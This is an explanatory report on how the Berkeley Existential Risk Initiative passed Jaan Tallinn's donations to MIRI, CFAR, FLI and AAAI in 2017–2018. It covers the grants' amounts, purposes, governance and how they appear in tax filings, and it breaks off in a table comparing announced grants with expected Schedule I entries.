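# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's Grants to Organizations, 2017–2018

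## How Jaan Tallinn's money reached other organizations through BERI

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that supports work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, founded it in 2017 to help university researchers with hiring, administration and technical work. Within months BERI had also begun regranting, which means passing on donations as grants to other organizations. Much of that money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to existential risk research.

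The three most important recipients were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). MIRI is a Berkeley research nonprofit that, while fundraising, described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world (MIRI, 2017). CFAR ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. FLI funded AI safety research and campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Kumar, 2018, *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*).

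### A service organization first

BERI incorporated in February 2017. In a funding proposal a few months later, it offered researchers "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support", and nearly all of the proposal concerned the first three. Its main partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. When CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside working hours, university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer, which freed a student who had maintained the center's website. It next hoped to supply machine learning engineers, typesetters and illustrators.

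The argument for doing this from outside the university was that it would be faster. A small nonprofit could try a contractor on a short project, typically for two months, before deciding on a longer engagement. Critch vetted each task for its impact and for whether someone else would do it anyway, and he consulted BERI's advisors. He ran BERI as a volunteer and wanted to give it at most one day a week, since he was also a full-time AI safety researcher. Later tax returns fit that plan. According to Siviq's *Andrew Critch*, a page of data from charities' filings, he worked without pay as BERI's executive director and board chair for 7.7 hours a week in 2018 and 8 in 2019.

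Critch had asked for $50,000 to get started. In March 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, paid $14,838.02 of it, which was all the money the fund had at the time, according to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017). Its manager knew Critch, trusted him to carry out the project and thought an independent body could help researchers faster than a university. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants) supplied the rest of the $50,000.

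Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, followed in July 2017 with $403,890. The sum matches two lines of BERI's proposed budget for the next year and a half, $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. The grant did not include a further $245,810 that BERI had suggested for other work. Open Philanthropy's staff explained on the *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* grant page that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services. The staff valued BERI insofar as it could provide those services to CHAI. Neither of these early funders cited regranting as a reason for its support.

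### Who paid for the first grants

BERI announced its grants program on 25 September 2017, with its first two grants of $100,000 each to MIRI and FLI. The date comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled largely from BERI's blog posts and reports. According to the same timeline, Tallinn gave about $5 million to the program in December 2017. That gift cannot have paid for the September grants unless BERI was counting on a promise of it.

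The start-up money cannot have paid for them either. When BERI wrote its proposal, it had about $50,000 available, made up of about $30,000 in unrestricted funds, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan. Open Philanthropy's money was for BERI's staff and the CHAI work. BERI must have had money from another source, or a firm promise of it, by late September.

Tallinn is the most likely candidate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking body that later took over some of his giving, says that BERI's Organizational Grants Program was funded by his "donations", in the plural. BERI had received more than $7 million from him by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry, so he gave about $2 million beyond the December gift at some point.

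BERI's 2017 revenue also suggests an earlier gift from Tallinn, though less directly. Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page puts that revenue at $8,278,780. The start-up money, Open Philanthropy's grant, Tallinn's December gift and two unrestricted $100,000 gifts received that same month (one anonymous, one from the Casey and Family Foundation) add up to about $5.65 million, leaving around $2.6 million unexplained. An earlier gift from Tallinn would account for much of the difference, but so might gifts from other donors, or a December gift worth more than the round figure suggests. No source dates an earlier Tallinn gift, and the payer of the September grants remains unidentified.

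The December money increased the scale of the program. In January 2018 BERI awarded CFAR $800,000, the largest grant on Rice's timeline, which runs to April of that year. Tallinn's gift went specifically to the grants program, whereas BERI could spend the two smaller December gifts on anything within its mission, including its own staff.

### What a charity in the middle adds, and what it costs

Tallinn could also give to these organizations directly, as he did with MIRI. When he gave through BERI, BERI became responsible for the money. BERI is a public charity, meaning a US tax-exempt organization under section 501(c)(3) that, unlike a private foundation, draws support from the public or from several sources. Money given to a public charity belongs to the charity. The donor may restrict it to a particular use, such as a grants program, but the charity's board has the legal duty to ensure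 it is used for charitable purposes.

The donor also gets staff and someone to make decisions. A person with several million dollars to give away has to find recipients, check them, agree on terms, send the payments and keep records. BERI already employed people for operations and said it could make funding decisions quickly. It also had Critch, who knew the small field of AI safety as an insider.

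Routing the money through BERI makes it harder for outsiders to trace. BERI files a Form 990, the yearly public return of a US charity, and Schedule I lists the domestic organizations to which it gave more than $5,000. Schedule B lists large donors, but the public copy of a public charity's return leaves out their names. BERI's *Transparency* page names only donors who have given explicit permission and combines the others into a single line for each year. A reader can therefore learn that Tallinn gave money to BERI and that BERI gave money to MIRI, without being able to match one sum to the other.

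MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists money that came wholly or partly from Tallinn on three separate lines: $1,631,447 under his own name, $1,101,000 under BERI's and $3,372,000 under SFF's. The first line alone understates his support for MIRI, probably by a lot, but the total of all three could overstate it because BERI and SFF have had other donors too.

### The Support Fund and the approval of grants

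A second legal entity, the BERI Support Fund, was created in January 2018. An entry in Rice's timeline says that the fund would create more oversight of grantmaking, followed by a bracketed "how?". The fund's 2018 tax return partly explains how. According to Siviq, the fund was a "Type I supporting organization" for BERI. A supporting organization qualifies as a public charity through its tie to another public charity, which in a Type I arrangement controls it much as a parent company controls a subsidiary. BERI could appoint a majority of the fund's directors.

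The fund existed to make grants in support of BERI's mission. Under its statement of purpose, it could benefit only publicly supported organizations whose activities fit BERI's charitable purposes and which were "not controlled directly or indirectly by a donor" to the fund or by someone related to such a donor. The fund also reported that it had taken no gifts from anyone who controlled BERI's board, or from such a person's family or companies.

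The fund, though, came too late to serve as a separate check on the grants of 2017 and 2018. In 2018 it received one large gift, property worth $1,532,801, from a donor whose name is withheld in the public return. It then began looking into possible grants but completed none that year. BERI itself did most of the fund's administrative work. The fund had its own board of three directors, with Critch as president, McKenzie Ashkie as treasurer and Raymond Arnold as secretary, but Critch also led BERI's board. Siviq lists the same three directors on the fund's last return, for 2021.

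It is unclear who made the final decisions on BERI's own grants to organizations. For its 2018 grants to individuals, BERI promised an anonymous selection committee of at least three people, at least 21% of them from outside BERI. The best evidence on the grants to organizations is a 2019 BERI notice, reposted by Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. In it, BERI called Critch "instrumental in making grants funded by Jaan's donations" and expected him to "continue to act as an independent advisor" to Tallinn's grantmaking. The word "continue" suggests that Critch was already advising Tallinn while running BERI. BERI did not state in the notice whether its board voted on each grant or whether Tallinn had a say over particular recipients.

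### Overlapping roles and the rules on conflicts of interest

The field was small in 2017, and the people making and receiving these grants often knew one another. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI and had co-founded CFAR, according to his biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund website. He also worked as a research scientist at CHAI, the center BERI mainly served. Tallinn had co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, and had donated to MIRI, as Fortune (2020) reported. In April 2018, Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage a new project for people working on existential risk in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of the sources for these ties argues that they improperly influenced a grant.

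On 19 October 2017, soon after BERI began making grants, Critch published a post on its blog titled *What we're thinking about as we grow - ethics, oversight, and getting things done*. According to Timelines Wiki, the post's section on ethics drew on an idea he called "deserving trust", which he had set out in two posts on his personal blog earlier that year.

He explained it with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A very reliable predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it foresees that you will take that box alone and leave a smaller prize behind. In one variant, you can see the large sum before you choose, so taking the smaller prize as well looks like free money. A person trusted with power is in a similar position, because others have already handed it over expecting that person not to exploit it. In the second post, subtitled "It's not about reputation", Critch wrote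 that he wanted to know, for himself, that he and his colleagues were "deserving of the implicit trust of the societies and institutions" that had empowered them.

BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy for practical matters that a personal standard like deserving trust doesn't settle, such as who should leave the room when a board discusses a grant to a member's former employer. The policy is part of BERI's bylaws, though the wording in force in 2017 may have differed from today's. According to the Support Fund's 2018 return, its own policy required every director, officer, board committee member and key employee to sign a statement each year that they had read the policy and would comply with it. They also had to disclose any financial interests and family relationships that could create a conflict. The listed disclosures don't include past employment at a recipient or a role in founding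 one, though either could come with a financial interest that had to be disclosed.

### The hand-off in 2019

BERI gave up this role after about two years. In the notice that Griffes reposted on 27 August 2019, BERI said it planned to hand off its part in making grants from Tallinn's donations to 501(c)(3) organizations. Critch would oversee the transfer of this work to one or more teams or processes separate from BERI. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmaking entities.

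SFF became one of them. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, a regrant of Tallinn's donations. Critch set it up with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-Process, its method of evaluating applications. SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide where to give. A changing group of independent assessors makes the recommendations, guided by the funders' priorities but free to support applications outside them.

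BERI soon received grants itself. In 2020 SFF gave it $247,000 for its collaboration with CHAI and gave CHAI $799,000, as CHAI (2020) announced. In its main round for 2026, SFF recommended $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz for BERI's general support, which BERI may spend on any of its charitable work. SFF's public table of recommendations lists the funder, the organization, the charity that receives the money and the purpose. Anyone tracing Tallinn's money through BERI's 2017 and 2018 grants has to identify the funder from other sources.

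## The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

BERI gave MIRI $100,000 in September 2017 and another $100,000 that December. MIRI's newsletters, fundraiser posts and donor lists show no BERI grant from 2018. BERI made two later grants to MIRI, of $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020. BERI's reasons for choosing MIRI are not available for any of the four grants. Most of the evidence comes from MIRI's own notices, which give little information beyond the amounts.

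### The first $100,000

Three weeks after BERI's announcement of 25 September 2017, MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that MIRI had received $100,000 from "the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and Jaan Tallinn". BERI made this grant before Tallinn's large December gift, and MIRI's credit to him is the most direct evidence that he also funded at least part of the earlier grant. It does not show how much of the $100,000 came from him or when he gave it to BERI.

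MIRI didn't mention a purpose for the money. Timelines Wiki doesn't list one either, although it does for several of BERI's later grants to other organizations. Critch and Tallinn had earlier ties to MIRI, but neither source gives those ties as a reason for the grant.

Anna Salamon, BERI's volunteer from CFAR, was also a director of MIRI in 2018, according to MIRI's tax return for that year, as reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Both of the 2017 grants came before she joined BERI. Under a rule described in the return, MIRI's directors must recuse themselves from votes on which they have a conflict of interest, but the rule doesn't cover BERI's decisions.

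### The year-end fundraiser

The second $100,000 arrived during MIRI's annual fundraiser in December 2017. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), published on 10 January, lists it among the month's big donations but misnames the donor as the "Berkeley Existential Risk Institute". A MIRI newsletter sent after the fundraiser used the right name and counted BERI among the campaign's largest donors.

This grant was separate from the September one. MIRI had announced the September grant as received by mid-October, and it listed this one among donations received in December. In July 2018, the GitHub user riceissa (2018) posted a table of donors' totals in *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data*, in which BERI's giving to MIRI comes to $200,000.

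MIRI did not name Tallinn this time. His December gift could have covered the grant, as could either of the two smaller gifts BERI received that month.

Again no one stated a purpose, but the fundraiser had a plan behind it. In its appeal, MIRI said it wanted to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, so that it could try new research directions alongside its mathematical work. It expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It set three targets, based on keeping enough money in reserve for a year and a half of spending:

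- $625,000 would let it carry out its hiring plans in 2018 but not in 2019.
- $850,000 would cover the plans for both years.
- $1.25 million would let it hire about twice as fast, or pay new researchers more.

MIRI's campaign had passed its highest target by 27 December and finished with $2,504,625 from 358 donors. BERI's grant was about 4% of that total. Without it, the campaign would still have raised $2,404,625, nearly twice the highest target.

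MIRI wrote in its appeal that, given its reserves, it might be a better year than usual for long-time supporters to consider other projects, though it knew of none where it thought extra money would do more good. No source gives the day of BERI's grant, so it is unclear whether BERI gave before or after MIRI reached its targets.

### No documented grant in 2018

MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018. The fundraising highlights in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) range from $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy to $115,000 from the gambling company PokerStars, and don't include BERI. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), which covers the $951,817 campaign at the end of that year, doesn't mention BERI either. On their own, these omissions are fairly weak evidence that BERI gave MIRI nothing in 2018, because a grant of $100,000, the size of each of the 2017 grants, would have fallen just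 below the smallest of the highlights.

MIRI's list of top contributors, last updated in April 2026, is a better test of whether BERI gave MIRI more money in 2018. It credits BERI with a lifetime total of $1,101,000. The 2019 and 2020 grants account for $900,000 of that and the two 2017 grants for $200,000, which leaves $1,000 that no source explains. Unless the list is incomplete, BERI cannot have made another substantial grant to MIRI in 2018.

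By the same arithmetic, MIRI seems to have credited the whole first grant to BERI, even though it had also named Tallinn as a donor. The list includes any matching funds that a donor's gift attracted, so BERI's December grant appears to have drawn nothing from the $300,000 that three professional poker players put up to match donations during MIRI's fundraiser.

### How much $200,000 mattered to MIRI

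MIRI's revenue in 2017 was $5,937,897, according to the tax data on Siviq. The two BERI grants came to about 3.4% of it:

$200,000 ÷ $5,937,897 ≈ 0.034

That share is low partly because MIRI's revenue was unusually high in 2017, at two and a half times the 2016 total of $2,358,852. In 2016, $200,000 would have been about 8.5% of revenue. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) attributes the increase to Open Philanthropy and to cryptocurrency holders, who gave generously as prices rose sharply. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the money in the December fundraiser.

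Spending is arguably a better comparison, since MIRI put much of its 2017 windfall into reserves. It spent $2,123,167 that year, so BERI's grants would have paid for about five weeks of its work. But MIRI was not short of money, as it ended the year with net assets of $7,646,931, more than twice what it spent in 2018.

No record ties either grant to a particular project, but MIRI did explain how it used the unexpected support it received in 2017 as a whole. It reported spending just over $3.75 million in 2018, almost $1 million more than it had projected. The largest share of the extra money went to recruiting, including eight workshops that introduced computer scientists to AI risk and about $170,000 for nine research interns. About $300,000 more went to securing and renovating a larger office, and some staff who had been paid well below market rates got raises.

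MIRI hired more slowly than it had hoped, adding three researchers in 2018. By May 2019 it thought it would most likely make six to eight of the ten hires it had wanted by the end of that year.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and its published doubts

In October 2017, between BERI's two grants, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) calls it by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. Each yearly payment of $1.25 million was more than six times what BERI gave MIRI in 2017.

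Open Philanthropy also published its reasoning, including its criticisms of MIRI. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. Its staff were not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other approaches to AI safety, and they found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. They also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended, because they had made few other grants in the field.

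Open Philanthropy said two things had changed by the time of the 2017 grant. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that no one has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. Second, Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it was less concerned about what a large grant to MIRI would signal.

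The balance of their technical advisors' views still left the staff skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. But they wrote that there was now a stronger case that it had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how much it differed from other work on AI safety. They added that they wouldn't normally make a grant of this size based on one review, but MIRI's thoughtfulness, its history of work on the problem and its distinctive perspective had already counted in its favor.

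Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. Its yearly payment was about 45% of the $2.8 million that MIRI planned to spend in 2018. It usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organization's funding, partly to protect the organization's independence, so MIRI needed other donors for the rest. BERI was one of those donors, but there is no evidence that it gave in order to fill this gap, or that it shared or rejected Open Philanthropy's doubts.

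### The 2019 grant and the claim about "largest funders"

On 1 April 2019, MIRI announced a $600,000 grant from BERI, three times the total for 2017, and a new two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy. MIRI explained that Open Philanthropy had set its amount by averaging the votes of a committee of staff and outside advisors, but it did not explain how BERI had chosen its amount. MIRI said it expected both grants to play an important role in its decisions as it expanded its research team.

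MIRI also wrote that both organizations "already numbered among our largest funders of the past few years". This is clearly true of Open Philanthropy, but BERI's documented giving up to that point was the $200,000 from 2017. The table compares that amount with the larger sums MIRI highlighted in its reports on 2017 and 2018.

| Source of funds | 2017 | 2018 | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | $1,400,000 | $2,650,000 |
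| Anonymous Ethereum investor in Canada | – | $1,020,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Donor of Ethereum in May 2017 | $1,010,000 | – | $1,010,000 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $763,970 | – | $763,970 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | – | $529,000 | $529,000 |
| Poker players' matching campaigns | $300,000 | $229,000 | $529,000 |
| Christian Calderon, bitcoin investor | $367,575 | – | $367,575 |
| BERI | $200,000 | – | $200,000 |

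BERI ranks eighth among MIRI's funders, and it could rank lower because MIRI did not report every large gift separately. Its two grants made up about 1.7% of MIRI's combined revenue for 2017 and 2018. MIRI had 637 contributors in 2018 alone, so a place near the top ten makes BERI one of its larger funders in a loose sense. But pairing BERI with Open Philanthropy, which gave more than thirteen times as much over the same two years, overstated BERI's importance.

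The lifetime total rules out the possibility that MIRI was counting another grant missing from its reports. MIRI may have been thinking of BERI and Tallinn together, as it had in October 2017. Tallinn had given MIRI $604,500 under his own name by July 2018, according to a table posted by riceissa, but the table has no dates, so he could have given some of that money long before BERI existed.

The description fits better after 2019. MIRI came to count on BERI's support, and its reserves estimate for its 2019 fundraiser included a further $600,000 that it expected from BERI early in 2020. MIRI (2020) announced that April that the grant was $300,000. MIRI lowered its estimate by the difference and did not say why BERI had given less. The grant brought BERI's total support for MIRI above $1 million, more than four-fifths of it from 2019 and 2020.

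## The grants to CFAR, LessWrong, FLI and a scientific society

Between December 2017 and March 2018, BERI awarded CFAR $1 million in three grants, five times its combined grants to MIRI in 2017 and 2018. The largest, $800,000, helped CFAR buy a house on the California coast for its workshops. BERI also gave FLI either $100,000 or $150,000 (the record is ambiguous) and gave $25,000 to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers.

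The table shows BERI's grants to these three organizations as Timelines Wiki lists them, mostly from BERI's regular activity updates.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | None listed |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | None listed |
| November 2017 | AAAI | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | None listed |
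| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | AAAI | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

The $800,000 grant is the best documented, because CFAR explained beforehand why it wanted the money and later reported what it had bought.

### Why CFAR wanted a venue

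CFAR's main workshops were four-day residential events, and it rented space for each one. In an update on its search for a venue, CFAR (2017) put the rent at almost $500,000 for the year, about a third of its $1.5 million budget and its largest expense after payroll. This covered about ten workshop days a month. Staff also spent around 80 hours per workshop setting up and clearing away.

CFAR had been looking for a property to buy for over a year. It had found inadequate septic systems and bad-tempered neighbors at other properties before it agreed on terms for the Bay Hill Mansion in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. It expected to pay between $6,000 and $10,000 a month for a mortgage and maintenance on a building it could use every day.

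CFAR's most conservative estimate was that it would save $380,000 a year. Its higher estimate, nearly $600,000, added staff time and assumed a third more workshops. This included rent for workshops CFAR wasn't yet running, so it overstated how far the budget could fall.

CFAR also expected a venue to change which programs it ran. In its year-end appeal, CFAR (2017) called the lack of a venue its "single biggest bottleneck" to running special programs, such as a summer program that prepared people for technical research on AI alignment. These programs cost more and were often free to participants, but by CFAR's metrics each had about 3.3 times the impact of an ordinary introductory workshop.

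With a venue, CFAR hoped to raise the share of special programs from about 20% to 89%, which by its calculation would make the average program 2.07 times as valuable. It also hoped to teach 33% more new participants. It multiplied the two:

2.07 × 1.33 ≈ 2.75

CFAR's appeal described the result as a 275% increase in its impact, but CFAR had estimated 2.75 times its former impact, which is a 175% increase. The estimate also assumed that untested workshops would do about as well as established ones. CFAR had measured its own impact and was asking for donations at the time, so the estimate is better evidence of what it planned than of what a venue would achieve. It is unknown whether BERI checked these figures or relied on them.

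### Buying the house

The purchase was still uncertain at the end of 2017. The property was in escrow, meaning a third party holds the money and documents until both sides have met the conditions of the sale. In a letter to its alumni, CFAR (2017) warned that problems with financing or permits could still prevent the sale. It preferred to cover the down payment with an institutional grant it had already requested, and the rest with a commercial mortgage. CFAR didn't name the institution, but BERI's $800,000 grant a month later fits the description.

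The $100,000 that BERI gave CFAR in December may have gone toward the fundraiser CFAR was running that month. The fundraiser had a target of $740,000, and CFAR announced on 10 January that it had raised $759,829, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. No source shows whether that total included BERI's grant, but if it did, CFAR would have missed its target without the grant.

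CFAR announced on 27 February 2018 that it had acquired the venue. In its *May Newsletter*, CFAR credited BERI's $800,000 with allowing it to make the down payment. It now expected to save $315,000 a year if it ran as many workshops as in 2017. Its most conservative savings estimate in December had been somewhat higher.

BERI classed the grant as general support, although both organizations linked it to the house. BERI awarded the money before CFAR announced the purchase, so if the sale had fallen through, CFAR could presumably have spent the grant on something else, unless the two had agreed otherwise.

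No source gives the purchase price, but CFAR's 2018 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, allows a rough estimate. CFAR's liabilities rose from $18,521 at the start of the year to $967,536 at the end, as expected if it had taken out the planned mortgage. If the mortgage made up almost all of the increase and BERI's grant covered the whole down payment, the house cost about $1.75 million.

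### What became of the venue

CFAR spent a few months renovating and furnishing the house, as it reported in August 2018 in *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future*, a page that collects its newsletters. The house, a former bed and breakfast, has about 5,500 square feet, with 12 bedrooms, 50 beds and a classroom for 40 people.

*CFAR Progress Report and Future Plans* (2019) counted the venue among CFAR's improvements because it reduced the cost and time of running workshops. CFAR's total spending averaged about $140,000 a month in the first ten months of 2019, compared with a budget of about $125,000 a month in 2017. It is hard to confirm the savings from these totals because CFAR changed its mix of programs in between. In 2018, for example, it helped run MIRI's eight workshops for computer scientists.

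The pandemic then interrupted the plan. In June 2020, less than two years after the house was due to open, CFAR announced a sabbatical from its usual program. At $315,000 a year, CFAR could have saved at most about $630,000 by then, less than the down payment. That comparison somewhat understates the grant's value, since CFAR still had the house. It now rents the house to other groups for retreats, according to CFAR's *Bodega Bay Venue Rental Information*.

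CFAR still depended on large donors after it had its own venue. At the end of 2019, it had enough money in hand or on the way to operate for about 12 months, short of its goal of 18. Open Philanthropy, which had given CFAR about $500,000 a year since 2016, had decided to end its general support with a final grant of $375,000.

### Why CFAR received the money for LessWrong 2.0

LessWrong is an online forum for discussing reasoning, decision-making and AI. In February or March 2018, BERI awarded $100,000 for the development of LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt version of the site.

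The grant went to CFAR because LessWrong was legally part of it. CFAR (2019) explained that LessWrong and two summer programs for students were "legally housed within CFAR" but had their own funding and management. Donors to the site had to pay CFAR, which held the money for LessWrong's use.

BERI's support for CFAR therefore totals $1 million if all three recorded grants to the legal entity are counted, or $900,000 if only the money for CFAR's own workshops and venue is.

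### The gap in CFAR's figures for 2018

According to CFAR's overview, its 2018 income was about $2.2 million, half of it general support from BERI. That half, about $1.1 million, is more than the $900,000 in grants to CFAR that BERI had announced for 2018 by the end of March.

The actual gap is larger than $200,000, because the $900,000 includes the LessWrong grant, while CFAR left LessWrong's finances out of every figure in its overview. Without that grant, BERI had announced $800,000 for CFAR itself, about $300,000 less than CFAR reported.

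The December 2017 grant could account for $100,000 of the difference if the money arrived in January, since the overview seems to track cash going in and out. The overview lists about $2.6 million of spending in 2018, about 40% of it on buying and renovating the house. CFAR's tax return shows lower expenses, $2,329,592, even though the return also covers LessWrong and the student programs. This is probably because standard accounts don't count buying a building as an expense, as the buyer exchanges cash for property of similar value.

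That still leaves about $200,000 unexplained. CFAR rounded its figures, but rounding probably can't account for the whole gap. Even if "half" meant 45% and income was $2.15 million, BERI's share would be about $970,000, more than the $900,000 total of the December and January grants. BERI most likely made at least one more grant to CFAR between April and December 2018, after the Timelines Wiki entries end. A grant of that size should appear on Schedule I of BERI's tax return.

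CFAR's own return can't confirm BERI's share because public copies leave out the names of large donors. The return shows revenue of $3,858,875 for 2018, about $1.66 million more than the overview. Much of the difference probably comes from funding for projects that CFAR excluded from the overview, including a $560,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for one of the student programs. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy also awarded CFAR $1 million over two years, and CFAR may have had to report the full amount in the first year.

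Despite these uncertainties, BERI clearly mattered much more to CFAR than to MIRI. It supplied about half of CFAR's income in 2018 and 3.4% of MIRI's revenue in 2017. CFAR could hardly have made the down payment from its reserves, since it began 2018 with net assets of $1,132,019, some of which may have belonged to the projects it housed.

BERI kept funding CFAR in 2019. CFAR had received about $1.5 million by 1 December, 84% of it in grants, and named BERI among the main sources. Subtracting the approximate amounts from the other funders it named leaves about $200,000 for BERI and any smaller donors. This would be closer to $350,000 if a November grant from SFF had not yet arrived.

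### One grant to FLI or two

BERI announced $100,000 for FLI in September 2017. Timelines Wiki lists a $50,000 grant from BERI to FLI in a separate entry for October, which cites BERI's activity update for that month and not the September announcement.

The wording suggests a new grant, which would bring the total to $150,000. The timing of MIRI's grant also supports this reading somewhat, since MIRI had received its full $100,000 within three weeks of the announcement. If BERI paid FLI on the same schedule, an additional $50,000 in October would have been new money. But BERI could also have paid FLI in two installments and mentioned one of them in its October update, and a reader compiling a timeline might easily have mistaken that payment for a second grant.

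FLI's reported revenue is compatible with either total. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which reproduces data from tax filings, gives its 2017 revenue as $2,305,931, nearly all from contributions, but doesn't break it down by donor. BERI's share would be 4.3% if it gave $100,000 and 6.5% if it gave $150,000. Schedule I of BERI's own return is a better source for the amount.

No purpose is on record for either sum. Tallinn, BERI's main donor, was an unpaid director of FLI at the time, so he could have known its needs well. That doesn't explain why the money went through BERI or how BERI chose the amount.

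### Two meetings on AI and ethics

The AAAI grants were much smaller, and each was for an event. In November 2017, BERI approved $20,000 for a conference called Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society. Early the next year, it awarded $5,000 for a symposium called "AI and Society: Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents".

The symposium took place at Stanford University from 26 to 28 March 2018, as part of AAAI's annual spring series. The papers listed in *AAAI Spring Symposia 2018* (2018), from the computer science bibliography dblp, include one that used patients' autonomy in medicine as a model for the wellbeing of technology users. Another proposed using a form of logic that deals with time to make ethical software agents more trustworthy. These subjects are not closely related to human extinction. BERI may have wanted to encourage work on safety among mainstream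 AI researchers, and $25,000 would have been a cheap way to do so, but Timelines Wiki gives only the names of the events, not the reason for the grant.

### The Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative

On 7 April 2018, BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI), "x-risk" being short for existential risk. Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage the project. BERI did not mention any specific planned activities in its announcement.

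BAXCI was a program within BERI, so money set aside for it stayed under BERI's control and should not count as a grant to CFAR, even though someone from CFAR ran the program.

Salamon now had roles at BERI, MIRI and CFAR. She had started working at MIRI in 2008 and was one of its directors in 2018, and she had become CFAR's president at the end of 2016. She began volunteering for BERI after it had made all the grants in the table, including the $800,000 to CFAR. If BERI did make another grant to CFAR later in 2018, she was probably volunteering for BERI and working for CFAR at the time. There is no evidence that she took part in BERI's decisions about grants to either CFAR or MIRI.

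## How the grants appear in tax filings and on the Donations List Website

The list of grants on Schedule I of BERI's tax returns should show whether FLI received $100,000 or $150,000 in 2017 and whether CFAR received more money later in 2018, which the announcements leave unclear. None of the sources on these grants reproduces that list for either year, but they do give BERI's total income and spending. The 2017 totals are large enough to cover every grant BERI announced that year. In 2018, the announced grants made up less than a quarter of its spending.

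### What a return can show

Schedule I gives each listed recipient's name, the amount and a purpose, usually in two or three words. BERI's 2023 return, as Siviq reproduces it, has two entries: $40,380 to the Centre for Effective Altruism for "New Project Research" and $26,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, as a "Sub Grant Award". They total $66,380, but the return reports $68,183 in grants to domestic organizations. The other $1,803 presumably went to recipients that got $5,000 or less, which BERI did not have to list. BERI's $5,000 grant to AAAI in early 2018 was also just too small to require listing.

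The figures follow BERI's accounting year, January to December, not the dates of its announcements. In 2023 BERI used accrual accounting, in which a charity generally records a grant when it commits to paying it and a donation when the donor makes a firm promise. If BERI used the same method in 2017, a grant it promised that December and paid in January would count toward 2017, rather than 2018 as it would under cash accounting.

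The yearly totals on Siviq show how long BERI took to spend the money it received in 2017.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8,278,780 | $668,662 | $7,610,118 |
| 2018 | $1,668,068 | $3,839,522 | $5,438,664 |
| 2019 | $860,570 | $3,505,219 | $2,857,038 |

BERI's revenue in a given year is a poor guide to what it gave away that year. Its expenses in 2017 were 8% of its revenue, partly because Tallinn's $5 million arrived in December. Over the next two years, BERI spent about $7.3 million and took in $2.5 million. It covered the $4.8 million difference with money left over from 2017 and still had $2.9 million at the end of 2019.

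### The announced grants and BERI's spending

The table sets the grants on Timelines Wiki beside the entries that Schedule I should contain if the announcements are accurate.

| Year | Recipient | Announced | What Schedule I should list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MIRI | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | $100,000, unless BERI recorded it in 2018 |
| 2017 | FLI | $100,000 or $150,000 | Whichever total is correct |
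| 2017 | AAAI | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2018 | CFAR | $900,000 | At least $900,000, including the money for LessWrong |
| 2018 | AAAI | $5,000 | Nothing, unless AAAI received more that year |

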